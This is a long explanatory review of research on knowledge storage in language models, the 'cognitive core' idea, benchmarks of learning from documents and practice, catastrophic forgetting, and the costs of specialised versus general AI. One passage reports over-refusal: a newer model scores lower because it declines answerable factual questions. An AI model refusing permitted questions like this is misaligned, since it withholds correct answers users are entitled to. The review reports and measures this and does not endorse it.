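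When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for both deep and shallow networks, from 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter. These counts include rewordings of the same fact. Varied wording is important because, in earlier experiments by the same researchers, models that saw a single fixed biography of each person could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it.

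At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for the details of about 294 million of the invented people, or half as many if each fact had appeared only 100 times. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory. In these experiments, rounding each weight to 8 bits barely reduced how much a model could store, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, or about 103 million people for this model.

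Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. They put the combined text at 20.5 billion words, so each word would have to carry less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average. Their own sample biography has 47.6 bits in 54 words, or nearly 0.9 per word, so the comparison only works if real articles and textbooks are wordier or repeat one another. That is probably true, but the claim is a rough guess. The 14 billion bits are also extrapolated from models no more than a fourteenth of that size.

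Models store knowledge much less efficiently from web text than from tidy biographies. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, raised this to half. Without the marker, even 1,000 appearances of each fact didn't quite make up for the junk.

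In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 25 billion bits for the 7-billion-parameter model. They trained models on data with nothing to generalise from, so that the models could only memorise, and their figure therefore measures total capacity for information of any kind. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the invented facts, although their models presumably also used some capacity to learn how English sentences are formed. For questions such as how many drug doses a model can hold, the 2-bit figure is the better guide.

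Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise until their capacity is full. If the training data keeps growing after that, they memorise less of it and start to generalise. Limited capacity may therefore be part of why models learn general patterns.

### What built-in knowledge costs

Most of the facts that real models lack are rare ones. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. For some of the harder questions, models had to name a computer scientist's field and one real paper, system, employer or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't do this reliably for scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. The best models answered 22 to 28% of the most obscure questions correctly, and Li thinks some of those answers were lucky guesses.

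Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 percentage points to a model's overall score. A model ten times as large should hold roughly ten times as many facts, but the extra facts are rarer than those the smaller model holds, so they come up less often. Longer reasoning can't make up for a smaller store of facts, because it can help a model retrieve only what is already in its weights. Across 30 models that Li tested with and without a reasoning mode, reasoning raised the score by 2.3 points on average and made no difference at the most obscure level.

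A fact that has just changed is also a rare fact, since most of the text about it was written before the change. Waiting for the next model helps only if the product uses it. Willison noticed that ChatGPT's voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. The cutoff was that early because voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than people expected, which users could not have known from a spoken answer.

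The errors can also be hard to spot, because a model that has learned only a little about a subject can still produce an answer that looks right. For several years, Li asked new models about the Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at his Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had learned that the contest existed but made up plausible names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

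Developers can reduce made-up answers by training a model to decline when it is unsure, but the model will then also withhold some answers that would have been right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% on Li's questions, while the newer Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. The newer model refused far more often, and a refusal scored no higher than a wrong answer, so Li doesn't think it had forgotten as much as the drop suggests.

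### The cognitive core

Karpathy thinks these facts may make models perform worse. In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he argued that pretraining does two unrelated things. It gives the network knowledge, and it builds the internal procedures that let the network solve problems and learn from its context. He would keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge, because he thinks models rely on it too heavily and do badly on tasks unlike what is common on the internet.

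His example was a program he had written to run on eight processors, using his own routine to synchronize them. The AI models that helped him kept trying to add the standard routine, which he had left out on purpose. That routine was so common in their training data that they misread code that did the job differently.

Karpathy described knowledge in the weights as a "hazy recollection" of the training text, and the context as more like working memory. Patel had calculated the size of the difference for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can hold about 0.07 bits per token of training text. For each token in its context, the model stores about 320 kilobytes, some 35 million times as much. As the difference suggests, a model answers questions about a book better with the chapter in its context, though these figures don't measure how well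 models use long documents.

In a June 2025 post reported by Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*, Karpathy described a cognitive core as a model with a few billion parameters that would run all the time on an ordinary computer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described much the same ideal a few weeks earlier. According to Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI would be "a very tiny model..."*, he wanted a tiny, very fast model with superhuman reasoning, a context of 1 trillion tokens and every tool imaginable, but said OpenAI wasn't about to ship it. That context would be nearly a million times as long as GPT-6 Astra's.

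Separating knowledge from reasoning could spare a model from computing with facts it doesn't need. In the blog post *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Sean Goedecke asks why a model looking for the most important email in someone's inbox should have to run its calculation through the weights that store the order of the kings of England. If an email does mention a king, a short summary from a search engine would be enough.

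Li's results give some support to the idea that facts and reasoning are distinct. At a fixed number of parameters, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month across 30 open models. Scores on Li's own factual questions rose by only 0.13 points a month across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers had learned to make small models reason much better without measurably increasing the number of facts they held.

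Li explains this by dividing a model's parameters into three parts:

- N = N(facts) + N(procedures) + N(language).

Better training can shrink the parts of a model for procedures and language, because a good method can replace a clumsy one, but not the part for facts, since nobody can deduce the year a museum opened. If that is right, facts take up a growing share of any model that keeps the same knowledge, and removing them shrinks the model by a larger fraction each year. But the formula is a way of thinking about the problem, and Li didn't find three separate sets of weights. Some of the improvement on GPQA may also come from developers training on questions like those in the test, as Sutskever suspected.

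### Removing memorised text

Language models can recite a surprising amount of their training text. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, reports in *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* that Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book when given the start of its first chapter heading. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Goodfire researchers Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this ability from OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and then checked which other abilities the model had lost.

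A model's loss measures how badly it predicts a text. Loss curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the weights are nudged in a particular direction. Suppose one nudge destroys the model's memory of a single passage out of 10,000 and raises the loss on that passage by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.001. A nudge that damages something every passage depends on, such as grammar, might raise the loss on each passage, and so the average, by 0.5. So when researchers average over a lot of text, the loss looks curved in directions that support shared skills and flat in those that support only a few memorised passages.

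Merullo and colleagues ran the model on about 20 million tokens. To estimate the curvature, they recorded the signals that entered certain grids of weights and the corrections that training would have sent back. They then split each grid into components and ranked them from most to least curved. In three of the model's later layers, they kept the top components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero, without training the model further.

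The researchers tested recitation by showing the model 64 tokens of a passage it had memorised and checking whether it continued with exactly the next 48. It did so 99.9% of the time before the edit and 3.4% of the time afterwards. They had used similar passages to choose which layers to edit, so a fairer test was a set of famous quotations they had kept aside, on which exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The other abilities declined much less.

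| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text in the context | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model seems to have kept the method but lost the ability to add the numbers correctly. It wrote the same working as the original model and correctly got 20, 80 and 160 sheep for three cities, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. People think of arithmetic as reasoning, but they also rely on memorised multiplication tables, as Goodfire points out. This loss would hardly matter for a cognitive core, since it could use a calculator.

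The edit also reduced accuracy on rare facts far more than on common ones. Accuracy on a country's largest city barely changed, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. A fact that appears in thousands of texts may come to rely on the same shared components as general skills, which would explain why the edit left it mostly intact.

This is good evidence that a developer can badly damage a model's memory while leaving some kinds of reasoning intact. But the edited model is still far from a cognitive core. It answered most factual questions from memory. It was no smaller, because the edited grids had as many numbers as before, and it was about 20% worse at predicting ordinary text by a standard measure. The logic tasks were also simple, such as working out whether a string of true-or-false statements is true, or following the rules of a made-up language. Goodfire still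 wants to test advanced mathematics, among other things. Merullo and colleagues warn that the removed memories may well return with further training.

### Does reasoning need stored examples?

Goedecke is sceptical of the cognitive core, although he would like it to work. People learn a method of reasoning from concrete examples and only later apply it more generally. If a model's ability to use the method still depends on those examples, removing them would remove the ability. Merullo and colleagues' result counts somewhat against this, since their model could still do logic after it lost the ability to recite. But the model had learned to reason while it had all its facts, and it kept the common facts afterwards. A model that never had the facts might not have learned to reason at all.

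Karpathy had already described this difficulty in a 2024 post that Willison quoted. He wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text. A proof on a web page is full of facts about its subject, so a model that trains on the page learns the facts along with the reasoning. He expected models to get larger before they could get smaller, because rewriting the training text to teach thinking with less trivia would take large models.

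Goedecke also doubts that a small model can reason well. He cites interpretability research from Anthropic in which questions about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger one also had patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet". If reasoning depends on broad ideas like these, parameters that seem to just store facts may be helping the model reason.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (*Why Larger Models Learn More*, 2026) found that extra size helps a model learn tasks as well as store facts. They added invented tasks, some common and some rare, to ordinary training text and trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on it. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complicated.

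They worked out why in much simpler networks, where each task consists of features that the network can learn one at a time. The value of a feature is how often its task comes up, multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error. A network with room for N features ends up with the N most valuable ones. Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the data and a rare one 8%, and the features of each task reduce the error by 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The values for the common task are then 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the best feature of the rare task has a value of 0.08. A network needs room for four features to learn that one, and with room for only three it learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains.

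In one experiment, the researchers withheld the rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. A small network learned a little whenever the task came back, then lost it as training on the common tasks overwrote the same weights. A larger network retained what it had learned until the task returned and could build on it.

So a small model that trains on ordinary web text will probably miss some difficult skills as well as obscure facts, and a search engine won't supply the skills. But in the simple networks, every task was easy enough for a small network to learn when trained on it alone. The small networks failed because of the other data in the mixture. Karpathy's plan to change the mixture, so that common trivia no longer crowds out rare but useful skills, may therefore still work. Distillation from a large model may do some of this already, and Goedecke partly credits it for how good small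 models have become. He notes that a Gemma model one fifty-eighth the size of GPT-3 scores about 65% on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with about 44% for GPT-3.

None of these experiments shows whether a small model can match a large one when both can look things up. Li tested what models remember, and Merullo and colleagues put the right document into the context themselves, so neither had a model work out what to look up and find it, which also takes knowledge. A model that doesn't know that drug regulators disagree might search for the maximum dose of Wegovy, take the first figure it finds and give a British patient the American limit.

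One compromise is a small model that stores common facts and looks up rare or changeable ones. It could store what Wegovy is, and that its limits vary by country and sometimes change, but look up the limits themselves. Models store rare and changeable facts worst, and there are far more of these than common facts, so leaving them out could save a lot of space, and the model would still have much more knowledge stored than Sutskever's fifteen-year-old.

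## How well do current systems learn from reading and from experience?

A frozen model can acquire knowledge by reading a document, or by doing a job repeatedly and keeping notes. In tests in the first half of 2026, models often misapplied what they had just read and learned little from practice. Since then, they have clearly become better at learning from practice. Progress in learning from reading is harder to judge, because the best-known scores come from models that are about a year old.

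### Learning from an unfamiliar document

The paper *Ask Before You Answer* (October 2026) gives 28.1% as the best reported result on CL-bench, a test of learning from unfamiliar documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 achieved it with a procedure called PSCI, which lists requirements based on the document and on examples of marking criteria, writes an answer, then looks for violations and repairs them. Without PSCI, the model solved 23.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so newer models may do considerably better.

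Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, published CL-bench in February, a benchmark with 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 marking criteria. Specialists spent an average of 20 hours on each context and its tasks. To stop models from answering from memory, they invented material (such as the legal system of a fictional country), altered real material, or used very obscure or recent sources. Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

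One context is the manual for SkyNet Logistics, a drone delivery system. The model has to turn an operator's requests into a series of commands from the manual, and offer a safe alternative if a request is unsafe. The operator wants drone D-998 to take hazardous cargo to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demands a command that skips the safety checks, though none exists. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to issue one. But its alternative left out the command that requests airspace, which the manual requires, and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria and got no credit, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets them all.

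The first ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 solved the most, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%, partly because it often broke rules stated in the context.

These scores look worse than the answers probably were. A task has 16.6 criteria on average. If a model meets each one with probability p, independently of the others, then

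- share of tasks solved ≈ p^16.6.

A score of 23.7% then corresponds to meeting about 92% of the criteria. Mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers, so the true share is probably lower, but many failed answers must have been mostly right. Whether a mostly right answer is good enough depends on the job. For example, a delivery plan without airspace clearance is useless even if the rest is correct.

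The same arithmetic makes the scores very sensitive to which model marks the answers. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1, which agreed with two other models more than 90% of the time. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the marker, and reports that GPT-5.4 solved 3.73% of the tasks and a Gemini Pro model 6.56%. It attributes GPT-5.4's low score mainly to formatting errors, and suggests that GPT-5.4 may also be a strict marker. By the formula, a fall in p from 92% to 82% cuts the score from 24% to 4%, so these low scores don't show that newer models read worse.

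### What models get wrong when they read

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and many had more than one type. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55% of its failures, misapplied information in 62% and broke a formatting instruction in 35%. The weakest models ignored something in the context in about 66% of their failures. Strong and weak models misapplied information at about the same rate, in 60 to 66% of their failures. So the stronger models seem to be better at noticing what a document contains, but they still have trouble using it.

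A task's difficulty also depends on what the model has to learn. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks that involved applying regulations, which mainly requires finding the right provision and following it. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks about new mathematical systems. Models averaged 11.8% on tasks where they had to work out a rule from experimental data or reason inside a simulated environment. A new employee has to learn both from written rules and from examples, since manuals leave out a lot that people pick up from past cases.

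GPT-5.1 did slightly better with more reasoning, solving 21.2% of the tasks at low effort and 23.7% at high effort. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve methods for helping models learn from a context and found limited gains over giving the model the whole document. The requirements were also available to the models. The researchers traced 95.5% of the items they checked to the task or its context, and almost three quarters of all the items were stated explicitly.

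In CL-bench, someone has already collected everything the model needs, which is not the case in most workplaces. A companion test, CL-bench Life, uses everyday messages, fragmented notes and activity records, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes as "messy, real-life context". Models also have difficulty learning from text and images together. On *CLBench-V*, which tests this, the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1.

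### When the document is wrong

A model that learns readily from its context will also learn mistakes from it. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this in *When Context Misleads* (2026) with 3,500 questions based on pseudoscience and other false theories. Each prompt contained a false rule, several worked examples that followed it, and a question about the real world. The prompts included hints, for example that the rule was somebody's personal theory, but no explicit statement that it was false.

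OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the six frontier models. Of its answers that were either true or implied by the false rule, 55% were true. The share for the other five ranged from 14 to 45%. In one family of open models, larger versions were better at learning valid rules from examples but slightly worse at rejecting false ones. As the models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 45 to 72%, while the share of true answers fell from 28 to 24%.

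Some of this depends on what the user wants. CL-bench rewards a model for accepting a fictional country's laws, while Li and colleagues penalise it for accepting fictional physics. A model has to infer from the wording which response is wanted. Models seem able to learn this. Li and colleagues trained four models on a mixture of rules that applied and rules that didn't, and the models improved at both tasks. Average accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points on the ordinary test and by 9.2 on questions about the real world.

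### Writing what was read into the weights

A model loses what it reads when its context is cleared, unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it. The simplest training method is to fine-tune the model on the document, but Allen-Zhu and Li found, using invented biographies, that models learn surprisingly little from a single wording of the facts.

One solution is to have a language model rewrite the document in many ways before training. Yang, Band and colleagues did this in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024) with 265 books and articles, about 1.3 million tokens. Their software listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then had a model write new passages about how they were connected. The new text was hundreds of times as long as the originals. After training on it, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters correctly answered about 56% of multiple-choice questions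 about these texts without being able to consult them, up from about 39%. Training on the original texts alone didn't help.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training material and learns which kind works best. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes, such as a list of things the passage implies. SEAL fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each set and tests the copies on questions about the passage, without showing them the passage. It then trains the original model to write more notes like the ones that led to the best results. In the main test, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after fine-tuning on the passage alone, and 47.0% after fine-tuning on the notes it had learned to write.

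Both gains are real but modest for material the model had just studied. A person would hope to score above 47% on a closed-book test about a single paragraph they had just read. The models were small, and larger ones may well learn more from the same notes.

A third approach changes the design of the network. An ordinary language model has fixed weights and a context that changes with every token, with nothing in between. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) proposes a network whose parts update at a range of speeds. Some update often and hold recent information, while others update rarely and keep for longer what has proved useful. Its prototype, Hope, did better than standard designs of the same size at predicting text and finding details in long documents. But the versions tested had at most 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size,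 so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

### Catastrophic forgetting

All of these methods have to deal with catastrophic forgetting, which is when training on new material destroys what a network had learned before. It can happen even if the network has plenty of room for both. Take a tiny network with two weights, whose output is

- y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Suppose a network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. It has to give 2 for the input (1, 1), and training has set both weights to 1, which is correct. It then has to learn that the input (1, 0) should give 3. The second weight has no effect on this input, so training on the new fact alone changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The network now gives the right output for (1, 0), but it gives 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1). Training on both facts together would have found weights of 3 and −1, which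 fit both.

The obvious remedy is to mix old training material with the new. Developers can do this when they train the next version of a model, but a hospital that wants to fine-tune someone else's model normally has no access to the original training data. Rehearsing old material for every small update would also take a lot of computation.

Another remedy is to change fewer weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model that has a large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. When they taught it new facts, they changed only the slots that it used heavily for those facts and rarely for ordinary text. They then tested how well it still answered unrelated trivia questions.

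| What the researchers changed | Fall in score on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| An added LoRA module | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The three methods were about equally good at teaching the new facts, so most of the forgetting was avoidable. An 11% loss is still a lot for one round of updates, and a system that learned every day would go through hundreds of rounds. Zweiger and colleagues saw this kind of decline when they used SEAL to teach a model one passage after another. The model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages.

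### Learning from a series of related jobs

Because changing the weights is risky, most systems that learn from experience keep a record in text instead. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) measured how well this works, using six sequences of related problems. It is separate from the similarly named CL-bench.

| Sequence | Problems | What a system can learn along the way |
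|---|---|---|
| Fixing a codebase | 19 | How the code is organised |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 | How different studies record their data |
| Querying a database | 40 | What the obscure table and column names mean |
| Playing poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed weaknesses |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How each shop's sales grow |

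In the database sequence, for example, the system answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and the "vrf" column records whether a review is verified. The system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and gets a higher reward for making fewer. Once it has worked out these conventions, it should need very few. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

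Each system does every sequence twice. In one run it carries its experience from problem to problem, and in the other it starts each problem afresh. If r is the total reward, then

- gain = r(with experience) − r(without experience).

A model's gain is the reward it earns with its history minus the reward it earns without it, so a strong model that learns nothing gets a high reward but no gain. Snorkel AI, one of the organisations behind the test, reports totals for one sequence on its *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard. GPT-5.4 earned 46.2 with its whole history in the context and 19.8 without any history, a gain of 26.4. Its gain was smaller with each of three memory systems.

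| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history left in the context | 46.2 | 26.4 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant | 33.8 | 14.0 |
| A notepad that the model updates itself | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | 19.8 | 0.02 |

Asawa and colleagues combined the results from all six sequences by dividing each gain by the largest gain the system could have made. For example, a system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, where 1 is perfect, has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context had the highest average gain of any system, at 25.4%.

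Keeping the full history in the context generally earned more reward than using a dedicated memory system, though the results for gain were less clear. With GPT-5.4, the average gain was 20.2% for Mem0 and 20.1% for the full history, but Mem0 earned less reward because it started from a worse point. These figures have wide margins of error, of 6 to 9 percentage points.

A memory system has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. It may drop a detail that a later problem depends on, or record a coincidence as a rule. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep an early conclusion even after feedback showed it was wrong. Keeping the full history preserves the evidence needed to correct such a mistake, but it didn't make the systems good learners. Even the best one improved little on poker, the codebase or patient survival, and no system found the hidden structure in the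 survival studies, although medical experts had confirmed that it could be learned.

All the models in the test date from spring 2026 or earlier, and Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems in late November. The twelve included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but nothing from the GPT-6 or Claude 5 families. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any system that changes its weights. Snorkel AI is working on scores for human participants, which readers could use to judge whether a gain of 25% is poor or respectable.

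### When the history no longer fits

The sequences in Continual Learning Bench are short enough for a system to keep most or all of its history. On longer jobs the context fills up, and the system can no longer benefit from keeping everything. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes agents that decide when to edit their context and what to remove. On ten long programming tasks, with a context limit of 128,000 tokens, these agents kept improving their work for twelve hours, as did agents using two other methods of managing the context. An agent with only the basic set-up stopped improving its work within two hours.

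Weaker models are worse at managing their context. In another test, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its context 2.6 times per task on average, while one with 9 billion averaged 1.4 edits and made none in half of the tasks. This may be one reason why memory systems that helped the models of spring 2026 only a little could help later ones more.

The ten tasks came from a larger collection, which *EdgeBench* presents as a test of learning from an unfamiliar environment. ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of TikTok's parent company, wrote the paper and found that average performance over a long run follows an S-shaped curve when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In the middle of the curve, each doubling of time brings a similar improvement. The speed of this improvement has doubled about every three months from one generation of frontier models to the next.

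That is very fast, but improving one piece of work for twelve hours is easier than learning a trade. An agent can make a program faster by trying many changes and keeping those that work, without learning anything that would help with the next program.

### Learning a board game by playing it

Epoch AI's benchmark EBR-bench lets people and AI agents practise the same unfamiliar game, *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose it because it requires little spatial reasoning and is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. One playthrough covers the first five days of the story and takes an experienced player two to four hours. Players have to discover the 21 objectives for themselves.

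An agent gets the rulebook, a map, a tool for looking up cards and a folder for notes. It plays the game ten times and is scored on the better of the last two playthroughs. Its context fills up several times during a playthrough, and each time software replaces the older text with a summary (called compaction). Anything the agent learns is therefore lost unless it is in a summary or in the notes.

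Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* also compares the AI agents with human players. In July and August 2026, Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience of games, and 13 finished. They used a text interface built on the same game engine, had almost exactly the same information as the agents, and could spend up to 60 hours. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour, plus a 25% bonus for achieving 10 objectives, which it labelled "better than AI", and another 25% for achieving 15. The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

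When the benchmark came out, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported that agents scored far below expert humans and showed little evidence of learning from play, even though some had played 30 times. Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, examined the agents' notes and found that the agents left contradictions uncorrected and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of strategy.

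GPT-6 Astra then achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to the summary of an October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. It did so by exploiting an overpowered card that lets a player avoid most of the game's difficulties, such as fatigue and slow travel. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it. Epoch AI accepted the trick as legitimate because the best human player had also used it, but banned the card from later tests to measure more than whether a model finds one trick. Epoch AI now says that frontier models perform better on average than the median human player.

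A clever enough player could do well in the first game just from reading the rules, so a high score doesn't prove that a model learned by practising. Epoch AI therefore compares an agent's score after ten playthroughs with its score in a separate run of two, in which it is told from the start that both count. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, in one version of the test, and other frontier models achieved two or three more.

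In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is the best evidence so far that a frozen model can learn a job by doing it. The comparison with people isn't exact, because Epoch AI can't make a person forget the game and start again. Instead, it measures people's improvement by subtracting their best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the last two. The human players knew that their first games wouldn't count and may have experimented more in them, which would make their improvement look larger than it was. If so, the gap between the models and human learners is smaller than measured.

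Epoch AI's tests also show that a larger context isn't always better. Before September, Epoch ran each model with two limits on how full the context could get before being compacted into a summary. Claude Fable 5 scored 12 percentage points lower with a limit of 250,000 tokens than with a limit of about 90% of its full context, but GPT-5.5 scored 13 points higher with the smaller limit. Some models apparently make better use of a good summary than of a very long record.

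### What a long context can replace

A long context can already substitute for changing a model's weights when the lesson is short and someone can write it down. Examples include the Wegovy dose limit, the column names in a database and a client's preferred format. Text is the better medium for such lessons because a person can read, correct and delete it, and because adding a note doesn't make the model worse at anything else. Models still don't reliably apply what they read, but better training on reading could fix that without changing the weights after deployment.

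Context length is a harder limit. An agent that plays *Earthborne Rangers* fills 250,000 tokens at least twice per playthrough, so ten playthroughs take about 5 million tokens, roughly five times what fits in GPT-6 Astra's context. An office worker who reads for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words, or roughly 160,000 tokens, and would fill a million-token context in six or seven working days. Once the context is full, a system depends on summaries and searches, and has to predict what it will need later.

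Notes work for months if the job has a stable core that fits on a few pages. They work less well when doing the job well depends on thousands of small adjustments that each seem too minor to record. An experienced claims handler, for example, may sense that a file looks wrong long before they can explain why. A system could retrieve similar old files, but CL-bench suggests that models are especially poor at working out a rule from a set of cases. Sutton and Javed's argument for continued learning is strongest for this kind of work.

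Pooling experience also gets harder as the number of copies grows. If 10,000 copies of a model each write ten pages of lessons, no copy can read them all before starting work. The developer can train the next version on the best of them, as Drexler expected. Today's methods work well enough for this because the developer can mix in old material and test the result before release. A single customer's copy that has to change every night has neither safeguard. Its weights would have to absorb new material hundreds of times with almost no damage, and in the SEAL experiments damage was visible after a handful of passages.

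## Is it cheaper to run many specialised systems or one general one?

In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, gave three reasons to expect AI systems to stay specialised. Specialised systems often perform better or are easier to build. For example, it was easier to make a separate program for each Atari game than one program that played them all well. Larger organisms also tend to have more specialised cells, and more complex economies have more specialised workers.

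The biological and economic analogies don't apply very well to AI. People specialise partly because each person needs years of training, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy it. A liver cell and a nerve cell carry the same genome but use different parts of it, so they are more like one general model with two prompts than two separately built systems.

A reader of the interview replied that companies will adopt whichever approach is cheaper for the same quality of work, and that ease of use matters too. A programmer could ask GPT-3 in plain English for a translation, while every narrow program had its own commands to learn. GPT-3 also accepted requests that nobody had built a program for.

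Garfinkel agreed about GPT-3 and added three more points against his own case. First, data can be scarce. A developer with a trillion Shakespearean sonnets would do best to train on nothing else, but Shakespeare wrote only 154, so it helps to train on English in general first. Second, a company may not know which tasks it will need done, and finding or building a narrow system for each new one takes time. Third, several systems that share a job have to coordinate, just as three people cooking a meal together have to work out who does what.

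Under Drexler's AI services model, if AI automates its own development, it might build and connect new systems so quickly that the problems of unknown tasks and coordination add little to the cost. Garfinkel wasn't sure whether to believe this.

### A simple cost model

Suppose there are N tasks, and customers send q queries (requests) for each one over the life of the systems. A specialised system costs f to set up for each task and s per query. A general model costs G to develop, a to adapt to each task with a prompt and some testing, and g per query. If both do the work equally well, the totals are

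- specialised systems: N(f + sq)
- general system: G + N(a + gq).

The general system is cheaper when

- N × [f − a − (g − s)q] > G.

The part in square brackets is what the general system saves on each task. It equals the saving on set-up minus the extra cost of running a bigger model.

As a hypothetical example, suppose G is $1 billion, f is $2 million and a is $50,000. Suppose also that each query costs 1 cent more on the general system and each task has 10 million queries. For each task, the general system then saves $1.95 million on set-up but costs $100,000 more in queries, a net saving of $1.85 million. It needs about 540 tasks to recover the $1 billion.

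| Queries per task | Tasks needed before the general system is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 10 million | About 540 |
| 100 million | About 1,050 |
| 190 million | 20,000 |
| 195 million or more | It never is |

At 195 million queries, the extra running cost cancels the whole saving on set-up, so adding more tasks no longer helps.

In this model, Drexler's automated development would reduce f. If it cut f to $200,000 and changed nothing else, the general system would break even at 20,000 tasks instead of 540. But the same automation would probably also make general models cheaper to develop. If G fell to a tenth of its value too, the break-even point would drop to 2,000 tasks.

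Real general models can cost far more than $1 billion. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to the analyst Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, though this presumably includes serving customers. But customers share the cost of a few models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

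A company with one job to automate can therefore ignore N. It can take the general model's price as given and compare the extra cost of its queries with the cost of setting up something smaller. A specialised system is worth it if

- (g − s)q > f − a.

With the invented numbers, only a job with more than 195 million queries would qualify for a specialised system. This suggests that general models will do many occasional jobs, and specialised systems will do a few that run constantly.

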